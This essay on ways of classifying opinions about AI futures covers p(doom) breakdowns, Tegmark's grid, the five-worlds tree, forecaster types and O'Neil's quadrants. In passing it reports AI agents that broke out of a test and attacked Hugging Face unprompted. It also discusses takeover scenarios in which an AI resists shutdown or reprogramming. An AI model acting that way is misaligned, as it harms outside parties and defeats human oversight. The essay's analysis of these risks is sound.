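If every step has a 50 percent chance, p(doom) is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 percent.

Growiec and Prettner chose values for several scenarios that roughly reproduce the p(doom) of well-known people, but they warn readers not to attribute the individual steps to those people. The table gives six of the scenarios and the resulting probability of each outcome. "Cornucopia" is their name for explosive growth under an AI whose goals are good and stay good.

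| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | No transformative AI | AI without takeover | Cornucopia | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 30% | 7% | 15.1% | 47.9% |
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
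| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 15.2% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80% | 18% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Three of these scenarios have a p(doom) between 15 and 20 percent. In "Radically Agnostic", transformative AI has an even chance of arriving. In "Machines of Loving Grace", named after an essay by Amodei, it certainly arrives, and people probably stay in charge of it. In "Grok Will Know Better", people probably lose control but probably do very well anyway.

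The breakdown puts the risk at zero if AI never takes over, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that it leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. Nielsen thinks misuse could be just as deadly, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage for a doomsday cult. Someone who feared only that scenario would have a p(doom) of zero by this formula, so a classifier who uses it should add a line for misuse.

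### Judging the same future differently

In this scheme, cornucopia requires a takeover because Growiec and Prettner think slow human decisions would hold back growth. Other people would call any takeover a disaster. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes him as saying that humans must remain in control of the future. He might agree with Growiec and Prettner about every probability in the table and still dislike the outcome they consider best.

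The disagreement is sharper when machines replace people. Suppose two futurists both expect that by 2200 people will have gradually stopped having children, and conscious machines will have spread through the solar system. One calls this extinction, while the other calls the machines our descendants and is glad they are flourishing. Growiec and Prettner count only human welfare, so to them such a future is worth nothing. Nielsen hopes for "a loving plurality of posthumanities", with many new kinds of minds, but he calls himself a partisan of humanity and wants people to be among them.

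Better forecasts won't settle a disagreement like this, but some disagreements that seem to be about values are actually about facts. The second futurist might change sides on learning that the machines felt nothing. A classifier should therefore look for a writer's verdict on a fully described future. For instance, Aaronson and Barak used the names Futurama and AI-Dystopia for two futures with similar technology but very different results for people.

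People also disagree about how much better a good outcome would be than the present. Suppose life without transformative AI has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and developing the technology carries a 10 percent risk of extinction but otherwise brings cornucopia. If cornucopia is worth 1.05, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1.05, or 0.945, and we should refuse it. If cornucopia is worth 2, the gamble is worth 1.8, and we should accept it. Growiec and Prettner favor refusing, because each increase in a person's wealth improves their well-being less than the last. They find that a benevolent planner would spend a great deal to reduce the risk, and might give up transformative AI if the risk couldn't be eliminated. The gains can outweigh the risk of extinction only if well-being can rise without limit as people consume more.

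Whether to delay AI also depends on whose lives count. Rudolf and Florence, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the benefits of AI, note that more than 50 million people a year die against their will, and hope that AI will speed up cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI could prevent all 50 million deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean the deaths of about 0.6 percent of the eight billion people now alive. Someone who cares only about people alive today should still accept the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points, and someone who also cares about future generations should accept it for a much smaller reduction.

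### Whether people can change the odds

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Nielsen similarly describes timelines as something "we are collectively deciding".

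P(doom) can be partly a forecast of what people will do. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 20 percent without new safety laws and 5 percent with them, and that the laws have a two-thirds chance of passing. Their p(doom) is ⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × 5, or 10 percent. Someone else might say 10 percent because they think the laws would make no difference. Only the first person has a reason to campaign for the laws. That person's estimate will also rise to 20 percent if the laws don't pass, even without any new information about AI. A classifier should record the probability with and without the action, if the writer gives both.

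### From forecasts to policies

Effective accelerationism holds that growth, innovation and energy are extremely important and that almost nobody gives them enough weight. Rudolf and Florence agree with this, but they criticize the movement for revering the "thermodynamic will of the universe" instead of human well-being. They quote its figurehead as arguing that nobody can stop the acceleration, so "you might as well embrace it". This combines a prediction with a recommendation, and the two belong on separate lines because people can still choose how to respond to something they can't stop.

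Nielsen says that many accelerationists deny or minimize the risk of extinction. A classifier shouldn't assume that all of them do, since a person who values growth for its own sake might want to accelerate even if the risk were high.

**Defensive accelerationism**, a name the programmer Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2023, favors speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that help attackers. Nielsen's similar proposal, "coceleration", is to speed up AI's capabilities and safety together, including kinds of safety that companies have no commercial reason to supply. Pachocki also wants to use OpenAI's most advanced models to defend critical infrastructure, although Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026) reports that he doesn't accept this as an excuse for reckless progress.

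These positions depend on whether a defense exists. Nielsen fears that science may discover cheap "recipes for ruin" that a small group could follow, and that no technology could stop some of them. The only protection would then be to avoid the research that leads to them. Anyone convinced that such recipes are common would have to move from defensive acceleration toward a halt.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Colbourn, among others, **call for a halt**. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people must make a superintelligence safe on the first critical try, because an AI that had taken control would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. If nobody knows how to make it safe, no country gains by building it first.

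Amodei answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore largely about facts, mainly whether anyone can make such a machine safe.

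In the autumn of 2026, several laboratory heads made **slowing down** their stated policy. Pachocki wrote on September 6 that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. According to The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*, he also expected that well-behaved AI could bring new therapies and broad material abundance. Two days later, Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its agents now did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers.

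Amodei's first essay followed within a week. He wanted a slower pace because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the access of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. In November he asked for laws that would also limit the speed of AI's self-improvement.

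Amodei distinguishes "pacing" from halting. He thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Using them for that would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That seems right, but it leaves open whether today's models can teach researchers much about a superintelligence.

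Other laboratory heads soon endorsed the slogan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* adds that Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported Amodei. But Musk apparently meant a different policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents broke out of a test. A classifier should therefore record what each person wants to slow (training, research or release), for how long, and who would have to agree.

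Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public, while others thought only stopping the technology entirely would be enough. A motive belongs in a note beside the policy, along with any sacrifice that supports the policy, such as OpenAI's decision in August to slow some of its training.

Amodei has changed his views on policy faster than his views on the benefits. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks, in which he complained that neither accelerationists nor safety advocates had given people something inspiring to fight for. Semafor summarized his position as saying that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he still expected the cures and the abundance, but wanted everyone to take longer to reach them. He needs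 a new policy entry for September, but his benefits entry can stay the same.

### Harms that already exist

Some critics of AI worry mainly about what it does now, such as software that unfairly rejects people for loans or jobs. This worry needs its own entry, not a low score on the singularity, because a person can object to biased software and also expect superintelligence by 2035. If a writer discusses only the software, the classifier should leave the lines about the singularity blank.

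Several critics would object to this separation, partly because attention is limited. Lennard calls executives' talk of doom a distraction from existing harms, and Horgan once made a similar complaint about the singularity and climate change. If a legislature has time for only one AI bill, a bill about superintelligence may well displace one about biased hiring. This political claim could be true whether p(doom) is zero or 50 percent, so the classifier can record it without guessing the critic's p(doom).

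Another reason is that both kinds of harm may come from the same companies and the same weak rules. Mediafax's *Șeful cercetării OpenAI avertizează* reports that Gina Neff, who directs a center for technology and democracy at Cambridge, criticized OpenAI's plan to concentrate on building AI agents for its own research. She wanted stricter regulation and safeguards, and said such agents were not a sufficient answer to cybersecurity risks, job losses, errors and fraud. A law that let independent auditors into AI companies might help with all of these and with the dangers that worry Amodei.

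Present and future harms are also hard to separate. Amodei treats the attack on Hugging Face as a warning about stronger AI, but for Hugging Face it was a break-in that had already happened. Losing a job to AI can likewise be both a present harm and an early sign of full automation. When a writer treats an event as both, the classifier should enter it under each.

The critics' more basic objection is that a scheme organized around the singularity makes other concerns look secondary. The objection is fair if the scheme has no entry for present harms, because every field would then be blank for someone who has spent a career studying biased software.

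## Combining the answers in grids, trees and types

By this point the record for one writer may run to twenty lines. Nobody can compare fifty such records at a glance, so most published schemes keep only a few of the lines. A grid shows where writers stand on two axes. In a tree, the classifier answers one question at a time, and each answer determines the next question. A list of types describes a few typical positions, and the classifier picks the one closest to the writer's views. A profile keeps all the lines, which makes it harder to take in.

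### Tegmark's grid

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) charted the controversy over AI that can match humans at any cognitive task. He thought most of it was about two questions, which he used as the chart's axes: when, if ever, such AI will arrive, and whether it will be good for humanity.

One of Tegmark's camps is the digital utopians, most of whom expect human-level AI within twenty to a hundred years and think it almost certain to turn out well. His main example is Google co-founder Larry Page. At a party in 2015, Page argued to Elon Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused him of treating minds as inferior because they were made of silicon. Tegmark also counts Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Richard Sutton as utopians.

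The techno-skeptics think superhuman AI is so hard to build that it won't arrive for hundreds of years. Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark he was 100 percent sure, not 99 percent, that human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime.

The beneficial-AI movement, Tegmark's own camp, thinks that human-level AI could well arrive this century, that a good outcome isn't guaranteed, and that safety research should therefore start now. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, represents this camp in the book. The chart also includes Luddites, who oppose AI and are convinced the outcome will be bad, but Tegmark doesn't count them among the schools he thinks deserve a hearing.

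Utopians and techno-skeptics agree that nobody should worry about AI, but according to Tegmark they agree on little else. Worrying makes sense only if human-level AI might arrive soon enough to matter and might then do harm. Brooks, a techno-skeptic, denied that it would arrive that soon, while Page, a utopian, denied that it would do harm. If a laboratory built human-level AI tomorrow, Brooks would lose his reason for being calm, while Page would have what he wanted. Evidence that machines were deceiving their makers would be a problem for Page's position but would have little effect on Brooks's.

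This is the best argument for using two axes. Someone who asked only "Are you worried?" would group Page with Brooks, against Russell. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) sets aside whether the effects of AGI will be good or bad and sorts people by whether they expect AI to transform society. That would group Page with Russell, against Brooks. Either question is reasonable, but it takes both to show that the three men hold three different positions.

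The outcome axis causes most of the chart's problems. Anyone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to decide whether it would be good. What Brooks told Tegmark is consistent with either a utopian or a Luddite view of the twenty-fifth century, so whoever draws the chart has to guess his position on that axis.

Tegmark's own camp doesn't fit the axis well either. In Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, he said he was optimistic provided people's wisdom in managing AI keeps ahead of its power, which will take planning and work. He dismissed whether things are more likely to be good or bad as a "quibble", and preferred to ask what would improve the odds. That preference distinguishes his movement, but the chart has no axis for it, so a campaigner and a fatalist who give the same odds of a good outcome occupy the same point.

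The utopians also disagree about who will enjoy the utopia. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines and be there to see it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) quotes Sutton as saying that the development of superhuman AI will be "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". He and Page weren't quite answering the question of whether AI will be good for humanity. The paper calls views like theirs deeply alarming. It also argues that unrestrained competition would be bad for the machines, since evolution rewards selfish traits and AIs, like other forms of life, could suffer.

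*Making AI Inevitable* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks utopians and pessimists differ in disposition and mood rather than on technical matters, and that he worries about extinction because he is "mildly depressed". If he is right, many people's scores on the outcome axis reflect their temperaments more than the facts about AI. Scores on the other axis may be no more informative. The paper finds that people disagree about whether AI will be transformative mostly because they rely on different metaphors and rules of thumb, and much less because of technical knowledge.

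### What cutting an axis in half loses

A grid can show each person as a point. A quadrant scheme, such as O'Neil's, divides each axis in half and records only which half of each axis a person is in.

Suppose a classifier scores optimism from 1 to 100 and splits the scale in the middle. People who score 49 and 51 fall into different groups, while people who score 51 and 99 fall into the same one. Adding a second axis makes this worse, because someone who scores 49 on both axes and someone who scores 51 on both end up in diagonally opposite boxes, as if they disagreed on both questions.

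The same thing happens with dates. If the cutoff is 2045, a person whose median date for AGI is 2046 falls in the same group as people who expect it in 2300, but not in the same group as someone who says 2044. Moving the cutoff to 2050 puts the 2044 and 2046 answers together and reclassifies everyone else whose date is between the two cutoffs, though nobody has changed their mind.

If every optimism score from 1 to 100 is equally common, learning a person's score provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information, while learning only which half of the scale they are in provides one bit. This comparison exaggerates the information lost by cutting the scale in two, because nobody can measure optimism to the nearest point. Variance, the usual statistic for how much people differ, is a fairer measure. If the scores follow a bell curve and the classifier cuts it at the median, the difference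 between the halves accounts for 2/π of the variance, or about 64 percent. The other 36 percent is variation within the halves, which the scheme ignores. The loss is large because most people on a bell curve are near the middle, where the cut is. If opinions formed two tight clusters, a cut through the gap between them would lose very little, so it matters whether real opinions form clusters.

Boxes also suggest that there are four kinds of people when there may be only two. This happens when the axes are correlated, meaning that a person's answer on one helps to predict the answer on the other. For two bell-shaped axes with correlation *r*, each cut at its median, the share of people in each of the two boxes where the answers go together is

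1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π

If the answers on the two axes are uncorrelated, each box holds 25 percent of people. With a correlation of 0.8, the two matching boxes hold about 40 percent each and the other two about 10 percent each, so one axis would describe most people nearly as well as two. For example, if almost everyone who expected AGI soon also expected a fast takeoff, a grid of dates against takeoff speeds would mainly show the same division twice.

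A nearly empty box in a grid can still be useful, because the few people in it hold one of two views that usually go together but not the other, and their reasons may be informative. Other boxes are empty because the answers that define them contradict each other. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible can't consistently expect it to cause a fast or a slow takeoff, so if they have to choose one, the classification will record an opinion they don't have.

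A grid works well when the purpose depends on two questions, almost everyone has an answer to both, and the answers are fairly independent. It is usually better to plot the points without dividing lines. A line is justified when something changes at that point. For example, a city choosing between a power plant that takes ten years to build and one that takes three has a reason to separate people who expect AI to need the electricity within ten years from people who expect it later.

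### The five worlds as a tree

A tree avoids questions that don't apply. In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak set out to do for AI what Russell Impagliazzo had done for complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds that might be ours, depending on how some unsolved problems in that field turn out, and gave them names like Pessiland and Cryptomania.

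In one of their five worlds, AI progress stalls. The other four depend on whether civilization recognizably continues and whether the result is good or bad for people.

| World | What happens | What regulation is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress stalls or costs too much, and AI disappoints people as nuclear power did | Not very important |
| Futurama | AI brings a change like the Industrial Revolution, remains a tool, and does much more good than harm | Keeping power dispersed, testing AI somewhat as governments test drugs, and hindering bad actors |
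| AI-Dystopia | The technology is similar, but it brings surveillance, mass unemployment and obedient machines that never refuse an order | Preventing this world is a main aim of regulation in Futurama |
| Singularia | AI improves itself without human help and treats people like a benevolent god | Unnecessary, except perhaps to speed AI up |
| Paperclipalypse | AI improves itself without human help and causes human extinction, through hostility or indifference | Probably futile, short of a worldwide ban with military enforcement |

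Three yes-or-no questions would make a grid of eight boxes. The tree has only five outcomes because, if AI fizzles, it skips the questions of what AI does to civilization and whether the result is a utopia. A techno-skeptic like Brooks can therefore stop after the first question.

The order of the questions also helps to explain why people who worry about AI disagree with each other. One reader of the post observed that some of them are choosing between Futurama and AI-Dystopia, while others are choosing between Singularia and Paperclipalypse. Critics of biased software and surveillance are mostly in the first group, and Yudkowsky is in the second. The two groups have already given different answers about whether civilization will recognizably continue, and a debate about regulation will go badly if it doesn't begin with that question.

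Aaronson and Barak said they had concentrated on extreme cases, that the real future might be a mixture of the worlds or something else, and that humanity could move from one world to another. They assigned no probabilities. They also contrasted their worlds with Impagliazzo's, which correspond to mathematical statements that exclude one another. We already live in one of Impagliazzo's worlds and don't know which, whereas the AI world we get depends partly on what people discover and decide.

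Readers soon raised cases that didn't fit. One wanted a category for a world that changes quickly and dramatically but in such mixed ways that people can't agree whether it has improved. The physicist John Preskill asked where a world in which we all become cyborgs would fit. Aaronson answered that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers life as a cyborg heaven, hell or neither. The last branch of the tree therefore depends on who is judging the future as much as on what happens in it. The post acknowledges that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, just as people today disagree about whether modern capitalism has mainly brought an escape from poverty or inequality.

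We can test how much the five worlds miss by comparing them with the twelve futures that Tegmark's book also lists, which Conn (2017) summarizes in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like animals in a zoo. This fits neither Singularia, because the humans are miserable, nor Paperclipalypse, because they are alive. In "Enslaved God", people confine a superintelligence and use it to create unimaginable wealth, so a machine with the powers of Singularia remains a tool, as in Futurama. In "Descendants", AIs replace us so gracefully that we regard them as our worthy children. One of Aaronson and Barak's readers would probably put this in Singularia, since he thought what mattered was whether anyone, human or not, went on to have a joyful and interesting life, but most people would also care that the humans were all dead. Tegmark's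 list includes more possibilities than the tree, but it has no sequence of questions, so it doesn't show what would lead to one future rather than another.

A more basic objection is that Aaronson and Barak chose outcomes so far apart that the worlds look like natural kinds, such as gold and lead. One reader argued that the boundaries between them could be extremely tangled. Two histories might be identical until one person makes one decision, and then lead to opposite outcomes. If so, the names of the outcomes give little guidance to someone trying to reach a good one. This seems right about Singularia and Paperclipalypse, which begin with the same kind of machine, but less of a problem for AI-Fizzle, since high costs and stalled progress would probably be visible for years.

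Giving each world a representative story also causes problems. The name "Paperclipalypse" comes from the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and the post describes such machines as having a strong but oddly specific goal. Yudkowsky objected that the danger doesn't require one strange goal. A machine might have thousands of desires, 90 percent of them easy to satisfy, and still use up the nearby galaxies satisfying the rest, with no happy humans in its plans. Barak replied that the post presented the single goal only as the usual depiction, and that a thousand strong goals were much the same as one. This matters for classification because someone who finds the paperclip story silly might still belong in that branch.

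The policies in the table also depend on such details. Aaronson and Barak call ordinary regulation futile in Paperclipalypse because they assume that almost anyone with a few billion dollars could soon build the fatal machine without exotic materials. If it took a trillion dollars' worth of chips from a handful of factories, governments would have a much better chance of stopping it, but the scenario would still be Paperclipalypse if they failed. A planner should therefore attach policies to the assumptions along a branch rather than to the scenario name at its end.

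People can make forecasts with a tree by giving each branch a probability. Suppose someone gives AI a 20 percent chance of fizzling. If it doesn't fizzle, they think civilization has a 70 percent chance of recognizably continuing. They put the chance of a good result at 60 percent if civilization continues and 50 percent if it doesn't. Multiplying along the branches gives AI-Fizzle 20 percent, Futurama 33.6 percent, AI-Dystopia 22.4 percent, and Singularia and Paperclipalypse 12 percent each. Calling this person a believer in Futurama would identify their most likely outcome but ignore the others, which have a combined probability of about two-thirds.

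The 245 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) were similarly divided. They gave Futurama 29.9 percent, AI-Dystopia 26.3, Singularia 18.3 and everything else 25.5. Futurama and AI-Dystopia add up to 56.2 percent, so the forecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would succeed and civilization would recognizably continue. If that happens, they gave Futurama only a 53 percent chance, against 47 for AI-Dystopia. But somebody will have to decide in 2050 which of the two has come to pass, and people could disagree about that while looking at the same world. The combined figure is more informative than the split between the two, because the split is partly a forecast of the judge's opinions.

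A tree suits planners, who need different preparations for different branches, and any subject where some questions make sense only after others have been answered a certain way. Someone has to decide the order of the questions. The branches also need probabilities, because a person who is unsure about the first question belongs partly on each branch.

### Three types of forecaster

Types include a reason for the belief, which grids and trees usually lack. Sarma and colleagues sort expert views on AGI timelines into three archetypes. One is the scaling maximalists, who think that present-day designs, with more computing power and help from AI with research, will produce AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. They expect better algorithms too, but consider them incidental. Sarma and colleagues give Amodei as an example.

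Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning, the method behind today's models, is a sound foundation but won't be enough without substantial new ideas. Some expect modest innovations to close the gap in the 2030s or 2040s. Others think AI will need much more radical changes, which may not come until the 2050s or later. LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses, and the ability to plan. He has proposed a design that would learn abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting the next word.

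Economic skeptics may accept either forecast. They think AGI would spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, partly because workers and voters might resist it. They tend to expect the transformation in the 2040s or later.

Sarma and colleagues say that economic skepticism is a separate dimension. The other two types disagree about what it takes to build AGI, while economic skeptics are talking about what happens afterward. Someone can expect AGI from scaling in 2029 and a largely unchanged economy in 2039. Giving this person only one of the three names would leave out half of their position. The list also has no name for the economic skeptic's opponent, who expects AGI to spread rapidly because it will solve the problems of its own deployment. Combining the two questions produces four positions: scaling or new ideas, each with fast or slow economic change. Sarma and colleagues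 also discuss disagreement over whether takeoff will be gradual, rapid or bottlenecked, and including it would raise the number to twelve.

They call the archetypes ideal types, meaning simplified pictures to compare real people with, and say experts may hold mixed views or change their minds. They recommend using the types to test a strategy. A policy that makes sense only if the scaling maximalists are right may prove premature, but a government that waits until everyone agrees may be unprepared. The archetypes work well for this but are less reliable as a description of the field, because they come from a reading of the literature (language models did most of the drafting, under human direction), not a count of how many experts hold each view.

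Because each type rests on a reason, one can say what evidence would count against it. Sarma and colleagues suggest looking at models that cost $10 billion or more to train. If these still fail at unfamiliar problems and long chains of reasoning, that would count against the scaling maximalists but not the economic skeptics. Researchers found that AI had had minimal effects on the Danish labor market by early 2024, which gives some support to the economic skeptics but is almost irrelevant to scaling. A point on Tegmark's chart does not allow this kind of test, because two people can give the same date for different reasons.

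Types have the same problem with boundaries as quadrants. A paradigm shift advocate who expects one clever innovation and AGI in 2034 is much closer to a scaling maximalist than to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Sarma and colleagues put at the skeptical end of the same type. The problem is worst for types defined by what their members reject. *Making AI Inevitable* describes its "skeptics" as an eclectic group who share only a disbelief that AI can or will live up to expectations. We learn very little about what a person expects from knowing that they are in such a group.

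A short list of types is the right choice for an audience that needs to remember a few lines of reasoning, such as officials preparing for a planning exercise. The list needs a clear reason for each type, and the types have to be answers to the same question. If they are answers to different questions, as they are here, the classifier should allow a person to have more than one type.

### Keeping the full profile

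A profile records an answer on every axis without combining them. One scheme, from a personal website, has five axes: whether AI is good or bad for humanity overall, whether AGI is close or far, whether takeoff will be slow or fast, whether control of AI should be centralized or decentralized, and what place humans should have. The last axis has three positions: AI should serve humanity, AI is part of nature and will succeed us, or AI is the creation of a new god.

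If each of the five axes had only two answers, there would be 2⁵, or 32, combinations, but the last axis has three positions, which raises the total to 48. Even with 32 boxes, the 103 researchers in the Cybernews survey would average only about three per box. Ten yes-or-no axes would produce 1,024 boxes, most of them empty. Thirty-two types are too many to remember, so a profile with this many axes is useful only if the classifier does not try to name the combinations.

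The ends of a scale need careful definition, and two of the five axes should each be split in two because their ends are not opposites. "Slow" takeoff in this scheme means that *reaching* AGI will be a slow, step-by-step process, while "fast" means that AGI, once it exists, could improve itself to superintelligence within days, weeks or months. Someone who expects a long road to AGI followed by a sudden explosion has no place on this axis. Similarly, "centralized" means strict regulation and "decentralized" means that everyone has access, but a government could impose strict safety rules and let anyone who obeyed them build AI. A single company could also control all advanced AI in a country without regulation.

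Counting the lines on which two people's profiles agree can mislead, because several lines may measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a profile has three lines for the dates of an automated coder, HLMI and AGI, and one line for whether the outcome will be good. Two people who agree on all three dates but disagree about the outcome will agree on 75 percent of the lines. If the classifier combines the dates into one line, their agreement falls to 50 percent. Neither percentage means much unless somebody has decided how important each question is, and for most purposes it is better to list the disagreements than to count them.

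A profile is the best choice for comparing a few people closely, tracking one person's views over time, or collecting material before anyone knows which questions will matter. It takes the most work, because every line needs evidence, and it will contain many blanks. But it is the only one of these forms from which a classifier can produce the others. Suppose a profile records that a writer's median date for AGI is 2035, that they see a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and that they believe safety research could halve that chance. A reader can infer that the writer belongs in Tegmark's beneficial-AI movement, but could not work out those figures from membership alone.

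## Judging a four-part scheme: O'Neil, Alexander and the use of classification in argument

People also classify views to argue against them. In her 2017 Boston Review essay "Know Thy Futurist", Cathy O'Neil sorted futurists into four quadrants and put herself in the last one. Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex with "In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future", which compared her essay to a sectarian pamphlet that claims to classify religions. Many later quarrels about how to sort futurists have followed the same lines.

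### O'Neil's quadrants

O'Neil classifies futurists on two axes, whether they believe in a singularity and how worried they are. She describes a singularity as a moment when technology improves so much, and at such an increasing rate, that existence itself changes. Machines might become self-aware, or people might join with machines and become something new.

| Quadrant | Members | Who O'Neil says they are | What she says moves them |
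|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Believes, not worried | Kurzweil; "seasteaders", who want floating cities outside any government's control; people trying to live forever | Mostly young or middle-aged white men, very rich, who have never been oppressed | Getting richer, and escaping death and disease |
| 2. Believes, worried | Yudkowsky and his followers; some effective altruists; Elon Musk, with reservations | Majority men, but more women than in quadrant 1 | Dystopian science fiction they read when young, and a taste for abstract calculation |
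| 3. Doesn't discuss a singularity, not worried | Techno-utopians on the lecture circuit; a futurist who works for the credit card company Capital One | More women still; not super-wealthy | Money and fame, which they get by selling ideas that please the super-rich |
| 4. Doesn't believe, worried | O'Neil | Majority women, gay men and people of color, with no money and little influence | Concern about harm that algorithms already do |

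Apart from her own quadrant, O'Neil is kindest to quadrant 2. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, have given a great deal to international charities, and she calls the whole group "fundamentally sympathetic figures". But she thinks they are simplistic about present problems. People in her own quadrant worry about personality tests that screen out qualified job applicants and risk scores that lead judges to impose longer sentences.

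O'Neil's stated aim was to understand futurists' motives and backgrounds, in preparation for a political struggle. She saw that struggle as one between oligarchs who want flying cars and eternal life and gig workers who want affordable health care.

Musk is the hardest person for O'Neil to place. He believes that superintelligent machines could be disastrous, so he belongs in quadrant 2 on both axes. She puts him there, but says he probably belongs in quadrant 1 because he is enormously rich and powerful. Neither axis measures wealth, so if being rich can move a worried man into the unworried group, the quadrants are partly social classes and the two axes don't fully explain who goes where. The same doubt applies to the seasteaders, since a person can want a floating city without having any opinion about machine intelligence.

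O'Neil says the people in Quadrant 3 don't specifically talk about the singularity, but people who never mention it may believe in it, reject it, or never have thought about it.

The worry axis also combines unlike things. Yudkowsky worries about extinction, while O'Neil worries about sentencing software. Someone who worries about both would go into quadrant 2, and the second worry would disappear from the record. (Tegmark's chart, from the same year, has no place for that worry either.)

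### Alexander's objections

Alexander first objects that O'Neil never argues about the future. He reconstructs her as reasoning that three of the groups contain too many privileged people and the fourth doesn't, so the fourth is right, there will be no singularity, and the future will be bad. O'Neil doesn't draw this inference, and she gives reasons for her worries about the present, such as the effect of risk scores on prison sentences.

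But Alexander is right that O'Neil gives almost no reason to doubt a singularity, and she makes forecasts that need such reasons. She says that machines have only a small probability of becoming self-aware and that existential risks are unlikely. She ends by saying that the worst case is "e-capitalism" running its course with ever more powerful tools, not a vindictive AI. If she were only studying motives, she wouldn't have to defend any of this. But she also ranks the worst cases, so she claims more than her stated aim can support.

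Alexander next objects that O'Neil doesn't understand what a singularity is. He complains that her examples of singularity technology include cryonics and the blood of young people, which have little to do with it. That is fair, although he overlooks the definition she gives before describing the quadrants. In Sandberg's terms, her definition combines accelerating change (A) with a shift to a new form of existence (F).

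Alexander defines the singularity as a point where technology advances at nearly infinite speed and nobody can predict what happens afterward. This also combines two meanings. Progress could become extremely fast in a direction that people foresaw, and a single incomprehensible machine could make the future unpredictable while most technology improved at its usual pace. Kurzweil, whom Alexander cites with approval at the end of his post, wouldn't qualify as a believer under this definition, because he makes confident predictions about what people will be like in 2045. Alexander himself departs from the definition when he predicts that everyone will be dead after a bad singularity.

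His third objection concerns privilege. He counts five technologies that O'Neil considers acceptable to worry about and finds that all five are forms of algorithmic bias. He also accuses her of listing "better quality of life through medical breakthroughs" among the things only privileged white men could want, but he misread her. O'Neil wrote that people in quadrant 1 talk about medical breakthroughs in public, but in private want technical fixes for physical problems and are impatient with cautious doctors. She was accusing them of presenting a selfish aim as a generous one, which makes sense only if medical breakthroughs are good.

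The count of five is also a little unfair, because O'Neil worries that Facebook's algorithm can manipulate democracy and that scheduling software keeps people in bad jobs. But both technologies already existed in 2017. Readers of her essay learn a lot about what people in quadrant 4 dislike but very little about what they expect.

Another objection, that the four groups aren't really in conflict, depends on what they have done since, and the evidence on that comes later.

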